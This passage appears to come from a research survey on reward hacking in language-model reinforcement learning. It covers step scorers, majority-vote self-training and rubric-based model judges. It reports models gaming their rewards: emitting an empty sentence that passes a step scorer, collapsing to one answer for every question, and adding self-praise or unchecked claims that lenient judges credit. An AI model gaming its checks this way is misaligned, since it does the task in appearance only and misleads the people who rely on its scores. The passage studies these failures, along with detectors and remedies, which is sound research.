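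With a scorer from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The scorer checks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. The model's sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step. Using the lowest score encourages the model to claim as little as possible, whereas averaging the step scores encourages padding, as in the blended runs.

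Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model's average was 0.246. Wording therefore accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better mathematics, since accuracy had barely changed. The model was also so weak on AIME problems that even a good reward might not have helped it much.

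The damage is clearer on easier problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same small model with the product of its step scores as the reward. It answered 31% of GSM8K's school problems correctly, compared with 71% after final-answer training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with either reward, at 92.0% with the product of step scores and 92.3% with final-answer training.

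A second step scorer showed that the training had worked only narrowly. Solutions from a model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the scorer that had supplied the rewards, but only 0.03 under the second. After training with VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' proposed method, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Accuracy on these problems was below 2% for both models, so anyone relying on the first scorer alone would have judged the worse reasoning to be better.

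VeriGate uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. Final-answer training gets no signal from such questions, which made up 45.6% of the MATH training problems for the small model at the start. If any answer is right, the rewards depend only on the answer key. Adding only this rule to the product of step scores brought accuracy on GSM8K back up from 31% to 71%.

The full method also credits each step with the scores of the steps that follow it, and compares these totals within the group. The small model reached 27.7% accuracy on AMC competition problems with this method, compared with 15.1% after ordinary GRPO. On the other five benchmarks, the gains ranged from zero to 2.6 points.

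VeriGate uses the step scorer only when every answer it can reinforce is wrong, so it depends on the scorer to identify useful steps in failed attempts. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder collections, so the method relies on the scorer for the questions where its scores are least trustworthy.

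## Training on the model's own majority answer

Most of the mathematics checks described so far rely on an answer key, but test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does not. The model answers each question many times, and training treats its most common final answer as correct. The check therefore tests only agreement, a surface constraint that a wrong answer meets whenever it is the most common one.

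*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method so that a model could keep learning from questions that come without answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question. A program counts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label, even if it has less than half the votes. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. The updated model writes the answers for the next vote, so the labels can change during training.

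### A question where the wrong answer leads

Suppose a model samples 20 answers to a question. Nine give the same wrong number, seven give the right one, and four are scattered among other wrong answers. The wrong number wins the vote, so GRPO gives each of those nine answers an advantage of +1.11 and each of the seven right answers −0.90. The check accepts 9 of the 13 wrong answers and none of the right ones, so Youden's index J is −0.69, which is worse than the 0 expected from accepting answers at random. On a question where the right answer wins the vote, the check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so J is 1.

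He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one update can move the leading answer. If its share is p, the new share is at most

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), with k = e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous version of the model. With k = 2, and with the wrong answer winning every vote, the shares change as follows:

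| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

The right answer's share shrinks in the same proportion as the shares of the scattered answers, so being the second most common answer gives it no advantage. If the answer that started at 45% had been right, accuracy would have risen from 45% to 96%.

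Luck can change the outcome, but only early on. In a vote of 64, the right answer beats the wrong one about one time in six. If the right answer wins the first vote, it leads by 52% to 33% after the update and will probably keep winning. Its chance of winning the second vote after losing the first is below one in a thousand. Real updates are much smaller than in this example, so a single lucky vote matters less and the answer that leads at the start wins more reliably.

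### Gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues trained models on each benchmark's questions and then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its progress closely followed that of a model trained on the real answers. It also improved on mathematics benchmarks it had not trained on. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

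Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish within the token limit, which was 3,072. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote 2,339 tokens on average before training and 624 afterwards. Its accuracy on them rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. The Qwen models' earlier training data may also have included MATH-500, as the experiments with random rewards suggested, but Llama-3.1-8B improved on it too, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

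### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove that if the updates in the table above continue, the probability of the leading answer approaches 1. They assume that the leading answer stays the same and that every update makes it more likely. The probabilities of all other answers shrink towards zero by a constant factor per update, e^(−1/β), which is one half in the example. The relative probabilities of the solutions that end in the leading answer do not change. They call this process sharpening because it makes the model's most likely answer even more likely.

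They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident text instead of one based on votes. In 22 cases the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the model could never become more accurate than its own initial majority vote. But after Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems, the average accuracy of its single answers was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial vote, so its most common answer to some questions must have changed from wrong to right. The theorem leaves out how training on one question affects answers to another, an effect that He and colleagues observed themselves. They trained separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers,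 and the model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

### How mostly wrong labels can still teach

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward is right if an answer key would have given the same one. For example, if the correct answer is 5, the model's most common answer is 7, and its other answers are 1, 2, 4 and 6, then those four correctly get 0 and only 7 is wrongly rewarded. Zuo and colleagues call a right reward from a wrong label a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were common because the model's mistakes were scattered. Its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all answers.

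The 92% is only about five points higher than a check would score by rejecting every answer, because the model was wrong about 87% of the time. Such a check would teach the model nothing. J is more informative. It equals 1 wherever the vote is right. Where a wrong answer wins with a sixth of the votes and right answers are rare, J is only about −0.17, so each correct label can outweigh several wrong ones. This protection weakens as the votes concentrate, and in the 45/35 example 80% of the rewards are wrong.

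Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how correct labels on some questions can make up for wrong labels on others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with 256 questions per step and 16 answers to each. Only about a third of the first votes were right. But all the questions share one set of parameters, and in batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. They calculated that the first update would still raise expected accuracy on 82% of the 76 questions where the vote was wrong.

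Wrong labels therefore do harm when their errors push the parameters in the same direction. Such pushes add up in proportion to the number of questions, while unrelated pushes partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. Making a batch four times as large quadruples the useful signal but only doubles the combined effect of unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They compared the expected update with the true one using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so training would have moved slightly against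 the true update. For majority voting, the cosine was about 1 on all five models they examined. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a wrong answer did more damage when it passed on every question.

The main comparison covers only questions for which the model's group of sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. Voting also produces updates on questions that the model always gets wrong, where a true reward gives no signal. Including these questions left the expected direction almost unchanged, but the part of the update pointing in other directions grew from 43% to 75% of the size of the true update.

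Training on votes produced a weaker model than training on true labels, even though the updates were similar. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen almost as much with voting (23.7 points) as with true labels (26.2 points). But the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Voting mainly taught the model to give its existing majority answer on the first attempt, as sharpening predicts. It also corrected some errors. Among the hardest test problems, 13 of 66 wrong majority answers became right, while 3 of 68 right ones became wrong.

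### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers for much longer and tested it on separate competition problems. At first it improved as fast as with true labels, and at its best it was about twice as accurate as before training. On the DAPO collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the training reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

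A model that gives the same answer to every question always matches its own majority answer, so it gets full reward regardless of the question. All questions share this error, so it does not cancel across a batch. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to every question. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

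He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of answers per question, but nearly every run eventually declined. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding confidence instead of agreement did not help either. Depending on how they measured confidence, some models wrote ever shorter answers and others repeated themselves.

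The number of questions made a larger difference. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more ended in collapse. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few questions with small, local changes to its parameters. Shafayat et al., who saw stable training on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, instead suggest that the model's sampled answers to each question soon all match, which makes every advantage zero and stops training before the model learns the universal answer. He et al. also trained on 32 problems chosen so that almost every majority vote was wrong, and accuracy on other competition problems still rose.

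Using a small set of questions protects the model's general ability, but training can still entrench wrong answers to individual questions.

### What happened to each problem

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME. They counted a problem as degraded if at least half the answers were right early in training and this share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They counted it as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. They found that 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned, while 44.5% were right from the start and stayed right. Average accuracy held steady or rose on every benchmark.

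The losses followed the pattern of the 45/35 example. Lin and colleagues examined the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up worse at or never mastered. On these problems, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none in the last third. Problems rarely recovered once the right answer could no longer win, so Lin and colleagues call the period before that point the extinction window.

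The ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one overstates the imbalance. Lin and colleagues class a problem that improves from 30% to 90% with those that showed no significant change. They also define "early in training" as the average of the first three checkpoints, so whatever a model learns quickly looks like something it already knew. Qwen3-4B improved from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500, yet only 0.4% of the problems count as learned.

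The Llama model also accounts for nearly four fifths of the degraded problems on MATH-500. It degraded on 53.8% of the problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Given the average drop in accuracy on the degraded problems, Llama's final accuracy should be at most about 44%, but Lin and colleagues report 52.1%. The two Llama figures may come from different points in training. The evidence that averages can hide losses is sound, but the size of those losses in Llama, the weakest model, is uncertain.

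### Flip rate as a warning sign

Without an answer key, a developer cannot see right answers disappearing, but can track the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. If the model in the 45/35 example stopped learning, two successive votes would disagree about 30% of the time. After a single update in favour of the wrong answer, they would almost never disagree. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate rose early in training and then dropped, and accuracy fell only later. For the Llama model on MATH-500, right answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped.

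A falling flip rate is ambiguous, because votes also settle when the right answer wins. Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, therefore also records whether a problem was ever contested and how dominant the leading answer has become. For each problem, it measures the flip rate over the last five steps, and it changes training in three ways:

- **Smaller updates while votes are unstable.** The problem's update is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × flip rate, so a flip rate of 0.4 reduces it by a fifth. Further reductions apply when one answer dominates despite recent flips, or has dominated without ever being challenged.
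- **A small reward for strong minorities.** While the flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least 8 of the 32 votes also earns a little. The right answer in the example would usually qualify with a 35% share, but only about half the time with 24%.
- **Skipped updates after votes lock in.** If a problem was once contested and one answer has since averaged more than half the votes, training skips it 70% of the time, up to a quarter of all problems per step.

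None of these rules distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A wrong runner-up earns the same small reward as a right one, and the last rule also skips problems on which the right answer has won the vote. The method slows the majority answer from becoming dominant, so that a correct minority answer has more chances to win a vote.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

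| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

On MATH-500, the share of problems that lost accuracy, including moderate losses, fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for the Llama model and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5. The share of problems newly learned stayed at 1% or below, so the method mostly preserves what a model can already do. Lin and colleagues expect it to work best when a model starts between 30% and 70% accuracy, because a weaker model has few right answers to protect and a stronger one has few contested problems.

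### Other remedies that add no outside information

Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from votes by the model before training and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. Giving the same answer to every question no longer earns a high reward, because that answer matches only a few of the labels. However, wrong labels never change, as with the answer keys that Zhu and Kang built from a model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues also found that fixed labels become less useful for training as the model changes. At step 20, the fixed labels were nearly as accurate as current votes (33% right compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes.

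A developer can also restrict training to questions on which most of the model's answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems with the largest majorities. Accuracy did not collapse during three passes through this subset, and it reached about the same level as when training on the whole collection with true labels.

Other methods keep all the questions but rely less on weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding only answers with strong agreement and using negative labels to rule out unlikely ones. An earlier method, RESTRAIN, gives several answers partial credit and penalises responses with low confidence. In results that Wilson and colleagues compiled, RESTRAIN achieved 97% of the gain from training on true labels with one model and 81% with another.

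Such a rule would help in the 45/35 example, where the wrong answer has less than half the votes. It would not help if 80% of the answers shared the same mistake, or if the model had collapsed and gave the same answer every time. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that these safeguards reduce the bias towards the model's existing beliefs, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

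### Remedies that bring in outside information

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) picks an answer by majority vote and uses Lean to determine whether to reward it. The system translates the question and the winning answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, every answer that agrees with the winner gets a reward of 1. Only the winner is checked, so each group needs just one verification.

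A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong or the system may simply have failed to translate or prove it. Chen and colleagues then use a fallback that favours popular answers among the losers. An answer that lost the vote gets

α(z − z̄) + cα²

and one that won gets −cα + cα². Here α is the winner's share of the votes, z is the share of the other losing answers that agree with this one, z̄ is the average of z among the losers, and c is 0.01.

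In the group of 20, where the four scattered answers all differ, the seven right answers get +0.10 each, the scattered ones −0.17 each, and the nine copies of the wrong winning answer almost 0. GRPO's standardisation turns these rewards into +1.04, −1.76 and −0.03. The fallback therefore hardly penalises the winner but strongly promotes the runner-up, which helps here because the runner-up is right. If the winner had been right and the proof had failed, the same rule would have promoted the most common wrong answer. Once all 20 answers agree, every reward is zero and the fallback has no effect.

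On training questions, 84.5% of the answers the Lean system accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right ones. A language model used as a judge accepted more right answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of its acceptances were correct. Errors remain on the Lean side because a valid proof can still establish a mistranslated statement. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability:

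| Model | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer even when its proof failed. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 34.2%, 7 points below plain voting, and they conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse. But under their formula, this reward is identical to plain voting, since the majority answer gets 1 whether or not its proof succeeds. The gap must have another cause, such as variation between training runs. It is larger than JURY-RL's lead over voting on any of the three models, so that lead is less certain than it appears in the table.

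Tools can provide evidence where a formal proof is impractical. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses tool checks to correct the vote. For example, if each answer confirmed by a calculation counted twice, the right answer in the 45/35 question would win by 70 to 45. This works only if the tool tests something the model could get wrong, because a program that repeats the model's misreading of the question would confirm the mistake.

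The simplest way to add outside information is to get correct answers for a few questions. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO collection, about 174 problems with known answers, and used them only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping at the peak on this small sample kept most of the gain. A developer could also use known answers in the reward itself. In Wang's arithmetic experiment, true grades for 5% of answers were enough to correct a reward that favoured copied mistakes. Stopping early is cheaper, but it cannot recover correct answers that the model stopped giving before accuracy peaked.

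## Answers scored by rubrics and model judges

A majority vote needs a short final answer that many responses can share. Advice to a patient has no such answer, so developers train on tasks like this with a rubric, a list of criteria a good response should meet. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions by having OpenAI models turn a reference answer to each question into a checklist. One question concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is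 risky. In shortened form, the rubric is:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose is partial to avoid overcorrection | 4 |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning its risks | −1 |

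A common way to calculate the reward is

R = (Σ w of good criteria met + Σ |w| of bad criteria avoided) / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight. The weights here add up to 23, ignoring the minus sign.

Suppose a response recommends 150 mEq and shows the calculation but never explains why the dose is partial. It should score 19/23, or 0.83. A lenient judge might mistakenly treat the low dose as implying the explanation and score the response 1, even though the rubric is sound.

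Suppose another response meets every criterion but adds that calcium can go through the same line. This advice is dangerous because calcium and bicarbonate can form solid particles when they mix. Even a perfect judge would give this response a score of 1, because no criterion covers the advice. Catching this error requires a better rubric, whereas a better judge would be enough to catch the missing explanation in the earlier response.

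### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their baseline used the same judge to give each response an overall score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In the method that did best overall, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score, instead of giving separate verdicts that were then added up.

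In a smaller experiment, they trained on some HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

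Much of the improvement came from the reference answer, which helped the judge even without a rubric. Generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

HealthBench is a weak test of whether rubric training improves anything besides rubric scores, because it also grades by rubric. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the gain there was smaller.

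*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for everyday requests. The researchers collected responses of varying quality to 130,000 requests and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model turn the ways a response could fail into yes-or-no questions. The same model scored pairs of responses on each question, with help from short programs when a program could answer the question. The researchers then used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response.

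Training with checklist scores was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, it raised the share of requests with every constraint met from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with either of two leading reward models lowered that share. But training with one of those reward models gave a much higher score on AlpacaEval (44.8% compared with 36.2%). When the 72-billion-parameter judge scored responses without a checklist, the AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 28.8%. Without the checklist, that judge had given full marks to a "Spanish translation" made of fragments from several languages, which it scored 0 when it used the checklist.

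### What a model learns from a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured judge errors and gaps in the rubric separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the responses against the same criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

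GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of its medical verdicts. In 10.3% of verdicts it credited a criterion that the majority rejected, and in 6.8% it rejected one that the majority credited. If the untrained model meets about 29% of the criteria, nearly a third of the credits it receives are mistakes. Youden's index is then about 0.6, so training would improve the model steadily if the errors were random.

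Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. With the weak judge in medicine, the share also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

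The share could also rise because genuine improvements became rarer, so the HealthBench score is a useful separate test. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although the training reward peaked only near the end. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level.

The mistakes were mostly ordinary misreadings. In 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response did not state, as with the missing explanation of the partial dose. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

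The panel also makes mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts on other responses, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point accuracy measure, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. So some credits that count as wrong under the strong judge may be right. Adding more judges might not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

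### How soon models find a planted bias

Model judges naturally have many biases at once, so it is hard to trace the effect of any one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B by GRPO, using either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of writing instructions. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. They used the score without the bonus as their estimate of true quality.

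They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the bonus made up a clear part of the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. The last column gives the final score on HealthBench for the medical runs and on IFBench for the others. Training without a bias gave 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench.

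| Training data | Rewarded feature | Exploited from step | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings and warm closings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
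| VerInstruct | Blessings and warm closings | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | Never | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model never exploited the last two features because they are rare in that kind of response, and that it might have done so with longer training. The model also exploited particular words on HealthBench earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

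The odds ratio resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues used for arithmetic, and here too the features that accompany good responses spread early. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor responses and took more than 450 steps to spread, but it then did the most damage, just as "python" did more harm than "Certainly". This pattern is at best suggestive, because it rests on only six exploited biases. The arithmetic experiments with individual phrases ran for at most 300 steps. Half of the exploits in the table had not begun by then, so a harmful trigger that seems to have died out in those experiments might have spread with more training.

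Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, did little to reveal the problem. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge favored some of the same habits.

They also built an auditing agent, a language model that searches the training log for signs of exploitation. It could read the questions, responses, rubrics and total rewards but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. With its better-performing language model, it detected all six exploits and dated them to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six but dated them less accurately. Simpler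 monitors that read sampled reasoning one response at a time missed all three exploits on HealthBench. Every run in this test contained an exploit, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse model

Developers can check math answers with fixed rules or a model judge. Rules mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, while judges tend to accept too many wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based check rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index was 0.90 for the rule-based check and 0.50 for the language model.

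Rules get worse as models improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that rule-based checks recognised 86% of right answers on average, and fewer when stronger models wrote more complicated answers. The researchers therefore combined the two approaches, using a small language model to re-examine only the answers that the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO with three versions of the check and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks:

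| Check | Right answers the judge recovered | Judge's acceptances that were correct | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0% |
| Rules and an ordinary model as judge | 49% | 68% | 57.3% |
| Rules and a judge fine-tuned for checking | 62% | 73% | 55.6% |

The two middle columns show how the judges performed on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. The fine-tuned judge did better on both measures, but training with it produced the weaker model. At about step 450, the training reward jumped and the trusted grade from GPT-4o diverged from it, because the model had begun to write wrong answers that the fine-tuned judge accepted. Language model judges in general can be led to approve empty answers.

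A fixed set of answers can reveal a judge's mistakes only on the kinds of answer it contains, and training can produce other kinds. The ordinary judge also had serious weaknesses, which the researchers found by probing it directly. They suspect the model in training was too weak to find them. If so, a judge that is safe for one model may fail with a more capable one. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out reasoning was more robust, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the trusted grade throughout training.

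The checklist experiments suggest the same thing. On a standard test for reward models, the reward model that did best on AlpacaEval picked the better of two responses more often than the checklists did. But training with it lowered the FollowBench score, which training with the checklists raised.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a judge that made none of these mistakes would reward the advice about calcium. To look for errors of this kind, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

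The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubric weights help explain the change. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that required the response to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% went to criteria against errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of required content the model supplied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of faults it avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

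General criteria against false statements carried 3.6% of the weight, while those for safety disclaimers carried 8.4%. On average, a model could therefore add both a false claim and a standard disclaimer and still raise its score, even under a perfect judge. Listing what a response should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since they did not train with differently weighted rubrics. Their instructions for the comparison without the rubric also favoured the shorter responses. The panel was told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The 78.4% might have been lower with neutral instructions.

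The gap was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points while the model's HealthBench score rose by almost half in the same run. A model can therefore make a large gain on HealthBench, which is also the main evidence in *Rubrics as Rewards*, even as its overall quality falls slightly.

A stronger judge still helped, cutting the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Useful negative criteria are hard to write, though. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written negative criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that these criteria had failed to anticipate the trained model's mistakes.

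### Remedies during training

One remedy is to add a general requirement to every rubric. In early runs for the checklist paper, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a requirement, with the highest possible weight, that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and suit its context. This requirement serves a similar purpose to the intent checks on writing constraints.

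A rubric can also change as the model changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses during training and turns the differences into new criteria. Models trained this way outperformed those trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall score. The test rubrics contained none of the added criteria, so the improvement was not limited to those criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) also adapts the rubric to the model's responses, and its reward explicitly covers whether the content is supported. Such a method could catch the calcium advice, but only if the model writing the new criteria can identify the advice as dangerous.

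*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model cannot tailor its responses to one fixed list. This might weaken habits that raise the judge's scores on particular criteria. The method cannot penalise faults that the full rubric doesn't cover, so *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts.

Even a complete rubric can undervalue a serious fault if the reward is a weighted sum. If the bicarbonate rubric gained a criterion against dangerous advice with a weight of 5, the response about calcium would still get 23/28, or 0.82. That is almost the same as the 0.83 for a response that leaves out the explanation of the partial dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the separate verdicts combine into a reward.

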